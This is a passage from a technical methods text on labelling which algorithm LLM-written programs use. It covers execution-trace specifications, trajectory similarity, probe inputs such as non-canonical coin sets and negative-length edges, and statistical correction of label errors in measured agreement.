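Gulwani and colleagues prove that trace embedding is NP-complete, so no known algorithm finds the right mapping quickly in every case. Their tool first rules out every pair of places whose values don't fit, then searches the mappings that remain. For one string-sorting problem there were about 10²⁶ possible mappings, and the tool had to check at most 866. On most problems it took less than half a second per program.

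#### Results and the labour of writing specifications

Gulwani and colleagues tested the method on 2,316 correct programs for three problems: anagrams, checking whether a list is sorted, and encoding text with a Caesar cipher. After inspecting 66 programs, they wrote specifications for 16 strategies in 95 minutes. Every program matched the specification for its strategy.

The perfect score shows that specifications can separate these strategies, but it does not give an error rate for new programs. The researchers revised the specifications whenever a program did not match, and then checked the results by hand on the same collection. The small number of inspections is more encouraging, because it means about 97% of the programs matched specifications written without looking at those programs.

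The work depends more on the number of problems than on the number of programs. The three large problems took about 32 minutes each, with an average of 772 programs per problem. In a second test, with 732 programs for 21 homework problems, the researchers spent 266 minutes on 66 strategies. This was only about 13 minutes per problem, but they had to inspect 149 programs, a fifth of the total. For a study with a dozen problems and thousands of programs per problem, writing specifications would probably be one of the quicker steps. However, these times come from the language's designers, who did not test it with other teachers.

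Small differences in coding can also force the researcher to revise the specification. The forward coin table usually matches the specification above, because it keeps rewriting entries. If the programmer makes it store a number only when it finds an improvement, the stored values become 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, and the program no longer matches. The researcher then has to add another version of the specification, even though the algorithm is the same.

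Grouping programs whose traces agree avoids specifications altogether. *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2016) does this with a tool called Clara. Clara puts two programs in the same group if they have the same loop structure and it can pair up all their variables so that each pair takes the same values in the same order. This ignores many differences in wording, and one group contained 15 ways of writing the same update.

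Clara's groups are far too narrow to serve as algorithm families. Clara sorted 12,973 correct programs for three simple tasks into 1,220 groups, 532 of them for a task that computes the derivative of a polynomial. One extra variable puts a program in a different group, because the other program has no matching variable. With key values, the researcher decides which variables matter, and that decision takes most of the work.

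Machine learning shifts the manual work to labelling examples. For *COSET* (Wang and Christodorescu, 2019), fourteen people spent more than three months labelling 84,165 programs for ten problems, using 38 strategies, such as bubble sort and merge sort, as the labels. A neural network trained on traces predicted the label correctly for 84.7% of the test programs, compared with 75.2% for the best network trained on source code. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising which of the ten problems a program solves. Renaming variables changed between 5% and 8% of the predictions made by the three source-code networks, but none of those made by the trace network.

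### Comparing whole trajectories

Specifications require a list of families, which may not exist when programs come from an open-ended search. In such a search, a language model proposes many candidate algorithms, and the researcher wants to know which ones are really new. Zhang and Lu's *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) presents BehaveSim, a measure that compares two programs by the intermediate solutions they produce. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) places BehaveSim among several recent methods for keeping the candidates in a search diverse.

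BehaveSim records a trajectory, the sequence of complete or partial solutions that a program goes through on one input. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the partial solution at each step is the list of cities visited so far. BehaveSim measures the distance between two such lists as their edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) divided by the largest possible edit distance. For numerical solutions, it uses straight-line distance, scaled in a similar way.

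One program may take more steps than another to do the same thing, so BehaveSim uses dynamic time warping, a method that can stretch either trajectory to make them line up. An alignment pairs the steps of the two trajectories in order, from the first pair to the last, and may pair one step with several steps of the other trajectory. For trajectories X = (x₁, …, xₘ) and Y = (y₁, …, yₙ), the distance is the smallest total over all alignments:

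DTW(X, Y) = min over alignments of the sum of d(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs (i, j) in the alignment

The similarity is then

1 − DTW(X, Y) / (length of the shorter trajectory)

BehaveSim averages this over different inputs and starting points.

We can apply the formula to the two coin orders by treating each amount as a step. The best alignment of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 with 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6 has two mismatched pairs, 2 with 3 and 4 with 2. If every mismatch has a distance of 1, the total is 2 and the similarity is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. If the distance is the numerical difference divided by the largest possible difference, 5, the total is 0.6 and the similarity is 0.90. The same two traces can therefore look fairly different or almost identical, depending on how the researcher defines distance. Key values avoid this problem because they have to match exactly.

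#### Four kinds of program pair

To compare BehaveSim with other measures, Zhang and Lu collected 30 pairs of programs of four types:

- **Type 1** pairs have similar code and the same results but take different steps. One example is two matrix multiplications with their loops in a different order.
- **Type 2** pairs have similar code but differ in both steps and results, such as a program that always moves to the nearest point and one that always moves to the farthest.
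- **Type 3** pairs have different code but take the same steps, such as recursive and iterative versions of bubble sort.
- **Type 4** pairs have different code and take different steps but reach the same results. Most of them are pairs of different sorting algorithms.

A measure of how programs behave should give a high score only to type 3. The table shows average similarities for some of the measures, where 1 means identical. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a piece of text.

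| Measure | Type 1 (3 pairs) | Type 2 (3 pairs) | Type 3 (6 pairs) | Type 4 (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (CrystalBLEU) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Embedding of the code (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Final outputs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw trace, compared by tokens (BLEU) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Raw trace, compared by embedding (Jina) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
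| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The measures based on tokens, syntax trees and embeddings all give higher scores to types 1 and 2, where the programs behave differently, than to type 3, where they behave the same. Comparing raw traces works no better. Zhang and Lu attribute this to noise, since a full trace contains many variable changes that have little to do with how the program solves the problem. They recorded the traces with PySnooper, a debugging tool whose logs normally include the text of each line as it runs, so similar wording in the code may also have raised the scores.

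BehaveSim gives the highest score to the right type, but its scores for individual pairs do not always separate one route from another. Two of the type 1 pairs are tree searches that differ only in whether they visit the left or the right branch first. Most lists of families would treat the two searches in each pair as the same route, yet these pairs score 0.69 and 0.68, while two pairs of different sorting algorithms score 0.79 and 0.78. No threshold can group the tree searches together and keep those sorting algorithms apart. The type 3 pairs all score exactly 1.00, so a researcher could count only identical trajectories as the same route, but that would split a family over choices as minor as which branch to visit first.

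BehaveSim is more useful for finding programs to inspect more closely. Zhang and Lu applied it to 30 generated programs for the travelling salesman problem and found two that behaved alike though their code was quite different. One was meant to account for how promising each city was for later steps, but a bug set all those values to zero. The other gave distance so much weight that its remaining terms made no difference. Both programs therefore chose the nearest unvisited city, which a structural classifier could easily miss because the code for a more elaborate rule remained in each.

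#### Programs without comparable intermediate solutions

Zhang and Lu limit BehaveSim to algorithms that improve or extend a solution step by step. A one-line formula for the coin problem gives the answer at once, so it has no trajectory to compare. The binomial formula for grid paths can be written as a loop, but its running product is not obviously a partial solution.

Dynamic programming is a harder case because it has many intermediate results, but they differ in kind from a greedy program's. For an amount of 68, a greedy program holds one 25, then two 25s, then two 25s and a 10, and each of these is part of the final answer. A dynamic programming table holds complete answers for smaller amounts, and most of them never become part of the answer for 68. A researcher could treat the whole table as the program's current solution, but the greedy program has no table to compare it with. BehaveSim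 can therefore compare two tables or two greedy programs, but it can't compare a table with a greedy program unless the researcher invents a common form for their intermediate results. Specifications don't have this problem, since each family can have its own key values.

### Noise and hidden steps

Long traces are repetitive. One common format records every variable's value whenever any one changes, so a loop that updates one variable a thousand times also produces a thousand copies of all the others. Recording each variable separately avoids this but loses some information about how variables depend on each other. If the key values are known, the simplest remedy is to record only those.

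Cutting steps from a trace can remove the differences that the researcher is looking for. The average similarity of type 4 pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.52 when Zhang and Lu cut the last 30% of each trajectory, to 0.64 when they cut half, and to 0.74 when they kept only a sparse sample of steps.

Programs that make random choices can produce a different trace on every run. The usual solution is to fix the seed, the number from which a random generator starts. Gulwani and colleagues also fix the order in which programs go through the elements of a set, which a programming language may not specify. The trace from one seed may not be typical, so Zhang and Lu suggest comparing many runs when there is enough computing time.

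Bugs interfere more with labelling from traces than with labelling from source code. Wang and Christodorescu give the example of a program that is meant to find the extra letter in a string but converts letters to numbers with the wrong function, which returns −1 for every letter. All the intermediate values were wrong, so the trace network mislabelled the program, while all the source-code networks labelled it correctly. Traces are therefore a poor basis for labelling programs that fail their tests.

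A small number of runs may also miss part of a program. In *COSET*'s collection, the trace network was less reliable when the test runs covered a program's possible paths poorly. *Learning Blended, Precise Semantic Program Embeddings* (2019) reports that a network given both the executed statements and the values reached 82.3% accuracy with about nine runs per program, slightly higher than the trace network's accuracy with about ten times as many runs. Recording which statement produced each value can make up for having fewer runs.

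A Python trace leaves out the steps inside many library functions. Much of Python's standard library is written in C, and according to the Python documentation's *Profiling and tracing*, a trace function receives no events for calls to C functions. A separate profiling function receives an event when such a call starts and ends, but not for the steps in between. If a program calls `sorted`, the researcher can see the list before and after but not the order of the comparisons. Tools that work on compiled code can record more of what happens inside these functions. *CASET* (2024) uses one such tool, Valgrind, to trace student programs, though its aim is to find their growth class. These traces record machine-level steps, which are harder to connect to key values.

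Sometimes the arguments of a function call are enough to identify the algorithm. If a program has to count the spanning trees of a triangle, and the trace shows it passing a 2×2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere to `numpy.linalg.det`, the program is using the determinant method.

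## Inputs on which different routes give different results

Greedy coin programs are correct only if taking the largest coin that fits always leads to the fewest coins, as the problem promises. Table programs don't need that promise, so a researcher can tell the two apart by running them on coins that break it. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, the greedy program returns 3 coins and the table program returns 2.

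A *probe input* is one on which programs using different routes give different outputs or fail in different ways. Most probes break a promise in the problem statement or go far beyond its size limits. The researcher runs the probe on the program exactly as the model wrote it for the original problem. Asking the model to solve a changed version of the problem is a different experiment, because the model can then pick a new route.

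Probes take little effort because they require no parser or instrumentation, but one probe is rarely enough to determine the label. Memoised recursion and breadth-first search also return 2 on this input, so it only separates greedy from the other three coin families.

### Coins on which greedy fails

Changing the coins doesn't always make the greedy algorithm fail. A set of coins is *canonical* if greedy uses the fewest coins for every amount, and an amount on which greedy uses too many is a *counterexample*. *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins* (Suzuki and Miyashiro, 2021) states that almost all real currencies are canonical, so a researcher will probably learn nothing by swapping in another country's coins.

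Kozen and Zaks (1991), in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, showed where to look for a counterexample. If a set of coins that includes a 1 has any counterexample, the smallest one, x, satisfies

c₃ + 1 < x < cₘ + cₘ₋₁

where c₃ is the third-smallest coin and cₘ and cₘ₋₁ are the two largest. For coins worth 1, 3 and 4, x must lie between 5 and 7, so 6 is the only candidate. For 1, 5, 10 and 25, the range is 12 to 34. Comparing greedy with a table on those 23 amounts is enough to prove that greedy works for every amount.

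The upper limit has a short proof. Suppose x is at least cₘ + cₘ₋₁ and greedy is optimal for every smaller amount. Take an optimal payment of x and remove one coin smaller than cₘ (if there is none, the payment already contains cₘ). The amount left is at least cₘ, so greedy pays it optimally and uses a cₘ coin. Putting the removed coin back gives an optimal payment of x that includes cₘ. Greedy also starts with cₘ and pays the rest optimally, so it is optimal for x.

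This search takes longer as the coin values grow. Pearson (2005) found a test whose running time depends only on the number of coins, n, and grows as n³. For each coin above the smallest, the test finds the greedy payment for one unit less than that coin. For each smaller coin, it then makes a new payment by dropping everything below that coin from the greedy payment and adding one more of that coin. The totals of these new payments form a short list of candidates. If the set has a counterexample, the smallest one is on this list.

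For example, with the coins 1, 10 and 25 (the promised coins without the 5), greedy pays 24 as two 10s and four 1s. Replacing the 1s with a third 10 makes 30 with three coins. Greedy needs six coins for 30 (a 25 and five 1s), so 30 is a counterexample. With the 5 back in the set, greedy pays 30 with two coins, so 30 is no longer a counterexample.

Randomly chosen coin sets also usually work. Lecture slides from Texas A&M University cite a result by Thane Plambeck that a random set of three coins with values below N is canonical, meaning greedy is optimal for every amount, with probability about (8/3)/√N, or 8% for N = 1,000. The researcher still has to find an amount on which greedy fails.

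The choice of amount matters because some programs ignore the coins they receive, such as the one-line greedy formula shown earlier, which has 25, 10 and 5 written into it. The table gives the results of four probes. The second comes from *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems* (2008). The last uses the old British coins, counted in halfpennies, which *Optimality of Greedy Change-Making* (Wagon, 2011) gives as a real currency that isn't canonical.

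| Coins | Amount | Greedy | Table, memoised recursion or search | Any correct program with 1, 5, 10, 25 written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 7, 10, 50 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 10, 25 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 48, 60 | 96 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

On the first probe, the greedy formula makes 6 from a 5 and a 1, so it returns 2 and looks like dynamic programming. On the second, a table with the old coins hard-coded returns 5 and looks greedy. The last two probes are better because each gives a different result in all three columns.

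### Unequal and negative links

The shortest-path problem specifies that all links have length 1. A researcher can only test inputs that violate this condition if the graph format includes lengths, so the original problem should include them even though they are all 1.

Suppose a direct link from S to T has length 5, and a detour through A has two links of length 1 each. Breadth-first search returns the direct route because it uses the fewest links, while Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford return the shorter detour. The University of Washington's *Dijkstra's Algorithm* (2020) compares this to air fares, where flying through a hub can cost less than flying direct.

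A link with negative length can make Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford return different results. Other notes from the University of Washington use four one-way links: s to a (length 2), s to b (7), a to t (3) and b to t (−3). The shortest path from s to t goes through b and has length 4. Dijkstra's algorithm processes t at distance 5, before it processes b. Versions that then treat t as finished return 5, but some versions still correct t's recorded distance when they process b, and return 4.

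Adding a link of length 1 from t to a new point u fixes this. Any version that processes each point only once gives u a distance of 6 instead of the correct 5, because it never processes t again to pass on the correction. The links must be one-way, because otherwise a path could go back and forth along the negative link and keep getting shorter forever.

Many versions of Dijkstra's algorithm put a point back in the queue whenever they find a shorter path to it. The University of Illinois's *Shortest Paths* proves that this approach is correct even when some links have negative lengths, as long as no loop has a negative total length. It also describes Moore's algorithm, which looks almost exactly like breadth-first search but adds up lengths and can process a point more than once.

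| Program | S to T (detour is shorter) | s to u (negative link) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, adding up lengths | 5 | 5 or 6, depending on link order |
| Dijkstra, each point once | 2 | 6 |
| Dijkstra, points put back | 2 | 5, or 6 if it stops on first reaching u |
| Moore's algorithm | 2 | 5 |
| Bellman–Ford | 2 | 5 |

An answer of 6 is therefore good evidence against Bellman–Ford, but an answer of 5 doesn't rule out Dijkstra. Running time can help tell them apart. On one family of graphs with negative links, the work done by the version of Dijkstra that puts points back doubles with every two points added, while Bellman–Ford's running time stays polynomial.

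### Rounding errors and recursion depth

Binet's formula for the Fibonacci numbers is mathematically exact, but programs usually compute it with 64-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. A Java program in the forum question *n th fibonacci with binets formula not accurate after 70* gives the right answer up to n = 70. For n = 71 it returns 308,061,521,170,130, which is 1 too high.

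The error comes from the stored value of the golden ratio, φ, which is too large by about 3.4 parts in 10¹⁷. Raising it to the nth power multiplies that relative error by n. For n = 70 the result is about 0.45 too large, which rounding removes. For n = 71 it is about 0.73 too large, so the program rounds to the wrong whole number.

The point of failure depends on how the program does the arithmetic. *Golden and Alternating, fast simple O(lg n) algorithms for Fibonacci* (2010) reports a golden-ratio method that worked up to the 74th number, so a larger input such as n = 80 is a safer test. *Twelve Simple Algorithms to Compute Fibonacci Numbers* (2018) points out that φⁿ is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number when n is above 1,474. A Python program then stops with an overflow error.

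Large inputs also expose recursion, because they exceed Python's default limit of about 1,000 levels. Three inputs together separate most of the Fibonacci families:

| Family | n = 36, one-second limit | n = 80 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | Too slow | Too slow | Recursion error |
| Memoised recursion | Correct | Correct | Recursion error |
| Table or two running values | Correct | Correct | Correct |
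| Matrix exponentiation | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Binet's formula | Correct | Wrong | Overflow error |

This assumes that the programs use Python's own integers, which have no size limit. A matrix program built on NumPy's 64-bit integers gives wrong answers from n = 93 onward, because the 92nd Fibonacci number is the largest that fits. A wrong answer for n = 3,000 therefore doesn't prove that the program uses floating-point numbers.

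### The stress tests of Narula and colleagues

Narula and colleagues ran two stress tests of this kind, one on the 36th Fibonacci number and one on a lopsided tree. Of the 735 failures among naive recursive programs, 699 came from the tree and 36 from Fibonacci. Programs in the other families failed too. In the table, an explicit stack is the program's own list of points to return to, Morris traversal walks the tree by temporarily changing its links, and a generator produces its results one at a time.

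| Test | Family | Programs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci | Naive recursion | 443 | 36 (8%) |
| Fibonacci | Memoised recursion | 265 | 132 (50%) |
| Fibonacci | Bottom-up table | 77 | 4 (5%) |
| Fibonacci | Two running values | 3,362 | 153 (5%) |
| Fibonacci | Matrix exponentiation | 166 | 13 (8%) |
| Tree | Recursion | 2,332 | 699 (30%) |
| Tree | Explicit stack | 1,711 | 325 (19%) |
| Tree | Morris traversal | 70 | 14 (20%) |
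| Tree | Generator | 10 | 8 (80%) |

These failures are poor evidence of which route a program took. Naive recursion accounts for 10.3% of the Fibonacci programs in the table and 10.7% of those that failed, so a failure barely changes the probability that a program is naive recursion. Among the tree programs, recursion accounts for 57% of the total and 67% of the failures, so a failure there is only slightly more informative.

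Wrong labels may explain part of this. Another likely cause is that the counts include programs that had already failed the ordinary tests, so unrelated bugs count as stress failures. The tree results also include unexpected passes. Under Python's default limit, every plain recursion should crash at 2,000 levels, yet 1,633 programs labelled as recursive passed. Perhaps the test environment or the programs raised the limit.

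The tests were originally meant to find programs that break on large inputs, and none of this matters much for that purpose. To use them for labelling, a researcher should first exclude programs that fail the ordinary tests, then set a fixed recursion limit and check that a reference program from each family behaves as expected.

### Several correct orders

Topological sorting doesn't require a broken promise, because one valid input can have several correct answers. Suppose task A must come before B, C and D, and D must come before B. There are exactly three valid orders, and three common programs each produce a different one when the input lists the tasks alphabetically:

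| Program | Order |
|---|---|
| Kahn's algorithm with a queue | A, C, D, B |
| Kahn's algorithm with a stack | A, D, B, C |
| Depth-first search | A, D, C, B |

Kahn's algorithm takes the available task that has waited longest if it uses a queue, or the one that became available most recently if it uses a stack. Depth-first search records B, C, D, A and reverses the list to get A, D, C, B.

Small coding choices can change these results. If depth-first search goes through A's dependent tasks in reverse, it records B, D, C, A. Reversing that list gives A, C, D, B, the same order as Kahn's algorithm with a queue. To account for such choices, evaluators can write reference programs for the common variants, run them all on a dozen or so graphs, and look for the variant whose output matches that of the model's program on every graph.

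### Programs that hide or imitate a route

Input checks can hide the result a researcher is looking for. A Java program for Binet's formula from The Algorithms, a collection of example code, rejects any n above 70, so it never returns the wrong value that the formula would give for the 71st Fibonacci number. The limit is still a clue, since the other routes don't need it. Checks can also make different routes look the same. If a topological sort receives tasks that depend on each other in a circle, a plain Kahn program returns an incomplete list and a plain depth-first program returns a complete but invalid one. If both programs check for circles, they both report an error.

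Some programs switch methods when an input breaks the problem's promise. One program shown earlier uses greedy only when each coin is a multiple of the one before it. Given coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it fills a table instead and returns 2. If the problem promised coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 50, the program would use greedy on every promised input, but the probe would wrongly label it as a program that fills a table.

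A hidden assumption can also imitate a route. This inner loop belongs to a coin table that stops at the first coin that is too large:

```python
        for c in coins:
            if c > a:
                break
            best[a] = min(best[a], best[a - c] + 1)
```

Stopping the loop at the first coin larger than the amount works if the coins are in ascending order. If the researcher lists them as 4, 3, 1, the loop stops immediately for the amounts 1, 2 and 3, and their entries keep a large starting value. The program then finds one coin for 4, two for 5 and three for 6. These match the greedy answers, even though the program compares every option it can reach. Each probe should therefore change only one thing, here the coins' values and not their order.

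Because of these problems, a label should rest on several probes that test different properties. For the coin problem, the researcher could combine the probe that uses coins of 1, 10 and 25 with one that asks for 50,000 in the original coins. Any recursive program needs at least 2,000 levels for that amount, whichever coin it tries first.

| Answer for 30 with coins 1, 10, 25 | Returns 2,000 for 50,000 | Recursion error for 50,000 |
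|---|---|---|
| 6 | Greedy loop | Greedy recursion |
| 3 | Table or breadth-first search | Memoised recursion |

A program that returns 2 for the first probe has the old coins hard-coded, so its algorithm must be identified another way. Distinguishing the table-based solution from breadth-first search requires an execution trace, because changing the coins can't separate them.

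## Combining the labels and measuring their error

Traces can separate every pair of coin routes, but they require instrumentation and a specification for each family. It makes sense to save them for programs that cheaper evidence leaves in doubt. Once a program has passed the ordinary tests, a researcher can proceed in this order:

1. Run the structural classifier and record its label, or "unknown" if it finds none.
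2. Measure how the program's work grows and check that the result fits the label.
3. Run the probe inputs and check that the outputs fit the label too.
4. Accept the label if everything fits. Trace the program if something doesn't, or if the classifier returned "unknown".
5. Trace a random 5% of the accepted programs as well, because the cheaper checks can all miss the same error.

The next table shows which coin routes each kind of evidence can separate. The growth check varies the largest coin as well as the amount. The probes use an amount of 30 with coins worth 1, 10 and 25, and an amount of 50,000 with the original coins under Python's default recursion limit.

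| Routes | Structure | Growth | Probes | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and table | Usually | Usually | Yes (30) | Yes |
| Greedy and memoised recursion | Usually | Usually | Yes (30) | Yes |
| Greedy and breadth-first search | Usually | Usually | Yes (30) | Yes |
| Table and memoised recursion | Usually | No | Yes (50,000) | Yes |
| Table and breadth-first search | Only if the search has a visible queue | No | No | Yes |
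| Memoised recursion and breadth-first search | Usually | No | Yes (50,000) | Yes |

A researcher who cares about the distinction between tables and breadth-first search should trace every program that shows signs of both.

Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, tested a similar order of steps on the related task of finding algorithms in Java code. Simple syntax-tree patterns discarded 97% of the methods, and a language model judged the rest. They estimate that this cut the running time with one model from 19.3 hours to 33 minutes. Precision also rose, because the patterns removed many methods in which the models would have reported an algorithm that wasn't there. However, the patterns also discarded 99 of 1,041 true implementations before the language model could check them. A route study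 should therefore run the growth check and the probes on every program, including those with a confident structural label.

### When the evidence conflicts

Letting the methods vote is tempting, but the majority can be wrong. Consider this program, in which `table` and `greedy` are complete solutions to the coin problem:

```python
def fewest(coins, amount):
    best = table(coins, amount)
    return greedy(coins, amount)
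```

The correct label is greedy, because the program builds a table but never uses it to produce the answer. Only the probe clearly indicates this, as the program returns 6 coins for an amount of 30. The classifier detects both greedy and table-based methods, the running time grows as it would for a table-based solution, and a trace shows the program solving every amount from 1 upward.

To confirm this, the researcher can work backwards from the `return` line, marking every value it depends on. The variable `best` stays unmarked. A quicker check is to delete the table and rerun the tests and probes. If the outputs stay the same, the researcher bases the label on the remaining code and records that the table was unused.

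Deleting code won't settle how to label the table program shown earlier that considers only the largest coin that fits. Its answer comes from the table, yet it also returns 6 for 30. The dispute is about what "greedy" means, so the label has to follow the family's written definition.

Growth in running time can also conflict with a correct label because of how the language implements a data structure. Chambon and colleagues point out that checking whether a Python list contains a value means scanning the list, while the same check on a set takes constant time on average. A breadth-first coin program that keeps its visited amounts in a list will therefore take quadratic time. If growth becomes linear when the researcher replaces the list with a set and measures again, the list caused the conflict and the label can be kept.

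### Hybrid and unknown programs

Some programs combine two methods. For a very large amount, a program might pay most of it with the largest coin and fill a table for the remainder. Both methods contribute to the answer, so the label should be "greedy and table", counted separately from programs that use only one method.

Other programs choose one method for each input. The researcher can label these by the branch that runs on inputs that meet the problem's guarantees, and record the condition that switches branches. The earlier program that switches between greedy and a table uses the table for the coins the problem guarantees, so its label is "table", with a note about the greedy branch.

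"Unknown" also covers different situations. A program may use a valid method that is missing from the list, the evidence about its method may still conflict after a trace, or the tracing tool may fail on it. Recording the reason helps because only a missing method requires adding a new family.

Counting "unknown" as a family makes models look more variable than they are. Narula and colleagues repeated most prompts five times at a sampling temperature of 0, which should make outputs nearly repeatable. Of 5,674 groups of repeats, 1,197 contained more than one label, but only 936 contained more than one actual family. In the other 261, the labels were a mix of one family and "unknown".

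Leaving out programs with unknown labels can make the measured agreement differ from the true agreement, and the researcher can show the possible difference as a range. Suppose two models each solve the same 100 problems, both programs have labels on 80 of them, and the labels match on 68. Agreement among the labelled pairs is 85%, but agreement across all 100 pairs could be anywhere from 68%, if the other 20 all disagree, to 88%, if they all agree.

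### Checking the labels by hand

To measure the error, people have to label a sample of programs. The sample should include programs from every model and family, because a simple random sample may contain almost none of a rare route. It should also cover every problem, because rules that work on one problem may fail on another. Sampling this way over-represents rare routes, so the researcher has to weight each program by the size of the group it came from when calculating overall rates.

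Two people should label the sample independently, using the written family rules, without seeing the model's name or the automatic label. They can then settle their differences by discussion, as three researchers did when they scored example programs for Neumüller and colleagues' prompts. Their original labels are worth keeping because frequent disagreement between careful readers suggests that the family definitions are unclear.

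A confusion matrix compares the agreed human labels with the automatic ones. For 100 programs from one model, it might look like this:

| Human label | Automatic: table | Memoised | Greedy | Search | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 46 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Memoised recursion | 5 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Greedy | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Breadth-first search | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The procedure labels 82 programs correctly, but its accuracy differs greatly between families. It labels 92% of the table programs correctly and only 67% of the greedy programs. Most of the wrong labels are "table", so the labels would make this model seem to use tables more often than it does.

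Labels for rare algorithms need particular care because even a low error rate can make many of them wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items belong to a category and 0.1% of the others receive its label by mistake, so about half of the items with that label are errors. Likewise, if models use breadth-first search in 1% of programs and the classifier wrongly applies that label to 1% of the rest, about half of the programs labeled breadth-first search use another algorithm.

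A count of zero is no more reliable than any other count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that detected about a fifth of known defect patterns in an AI agent's conversations, and in one case reported no defects. The paper concludes that, without human labels, such a zero puts no limit on the true rate. If a classifier never reports breadth-first search, someone has to read a sample of programs with other labels before concluding that the models never use it.

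### How label errors change measured agreement

Suppose a problem has two routes and the procedure mislabels 13% of programs, the rate at which Narula and colleagues' classifier differed from its reference labels. Assume that the errors are symmetric, so each route is equally likely to be mistaken for the other, and independent, so an error on one model's program doesn't affect the chance of an error on another's. Now take one program from each of two models. Their labels correctly show whether the routes match if both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability

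0.87² + 0.13² = 0.774

If the models truly agree on 90% of problems, the measured agreement is

0.90 × 0.774 + 0.10 × 0.226 = 0.719

or about 72%. Even an error rate of 3% would reduce 90% to 85%. Errors of this kind pull agreement towards 50%, so they raise low values as well, and a true agreement of 10% would appear as 28%.

Collecting more programs doesn't remove this distortion. With two routes and a symmetric 13% error, a model that always fills a table would appear to do so 87% of the time, no matter how many programs it wrote. A 40-point difference between two prompts would appear as about 30 points. Narula and colleagues instead treat the 13% error as random noise of about ±5 percentage points in a share based on 40 programs. If the errors don't depend on the prompt, the shifts in their study are more likely to be too small than too large.

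Errors linked to coding style can make models appear to agree more often than they do. Suppose model A fills a table on all 100 problems, while model B fills one on 74 and uses a greedy algorithm on the other 26. The true agreement is 74%. Suppose also that B always stores its running count in a variable called `dp`, and that the classifier treats this name as a sign of dynamic programming, so it labels every program as a table. That is 26 errors in 200 programs, again 13%, but the measured agreement is 100%. Independent errors at the same rate would have lowered the measured agreement to 63%.

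Labeling errors can distort models' scores without changing their ranking. Chambon and colleagues randomly changed about 15% of the correct growth classes in their benchmark. Ten models' scores at predicting running time fell by around 14%, but their ranking stayed the same because the changes affected them almost equally. The experiment did not include errors that depend on a model's style, which are the main danger when comparing routes.

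### Correcting or bounding the estimate

If the error rates are known, a researcher can estimate the true share of a route from the measured one. *Sensitivity* is the share of true tables that receive the label "table", and *specificity* is the share of other programs that don't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

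true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.80 and a measured share of 65%, the estimate is 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

The same formula works for agreement if the unit is a pair of programs and the label is "same route" or "different routes". In the symmetric example, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.774, and the formula corrects the measured agreement of 72% to the true 90%. But the result depends heavily on the error rate. If the researcher finds 13 errors in a hand-labelled sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 21%, and the corrected agreement from 81% to 100%. A sample of 400 with the same error rate only narrows the range for corrected agreement to 84% to 99%. Reducing the errors with probes and traces is therefore more useful than correcting for them afterwards.

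Hand-labelling pairs of programs avoids the assumption that errors in the two programs' labels are independent, because the sample captures errors that affect both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to pairs to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its calibration sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so it had to assume that the error rates also applied to those pairs. It calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers as well as the error rates. A route study can resample whole problems, since programs for the same problem tend to resemble each other.

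Each model, or each pair of models, needs its own error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark exam answers from two small models and measured each judge's quality as J, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5. When J differs this much between two models, using one set of error rates for both can give a confident result in the wrong direction.

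Correcting two models' measured shares with the same error rates can't reverse their order, even when the order is wrong. Suppose model A uses tables in 60% of its programs and model B in 55%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B. The measured shares are then 59% for A and 61% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 62.5%, so B still appears to use tables more often.

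Fiedler also tests a method that avoids dividing by J. In its simplest form, it takes the share found by hand, adds the classifier's share in the full collection, and subtracts the classifier's share in the hand-labelled sample. If people label 60% of the sample as tables, and the classifier labels 66% of the sample and 65% of the full collection as tables, the estimate is 60 + 65 − 66 = 59%. This method also requires a separate sample for each model, but it stayed more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was poor.

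When the sample is too small for any correction, a bound on the error may be enough. Two labels can be wrongly counted as agreeing or disagreeing only if at least one of them is wrong, so the measured agreement differs from the true agreement by at most the sum of the two models' error rates. In the `dp` example, where those rates are 0% and 26%, a measured agreement of 100% means only that the models agree on at least 74% of problems, which is the true figure.

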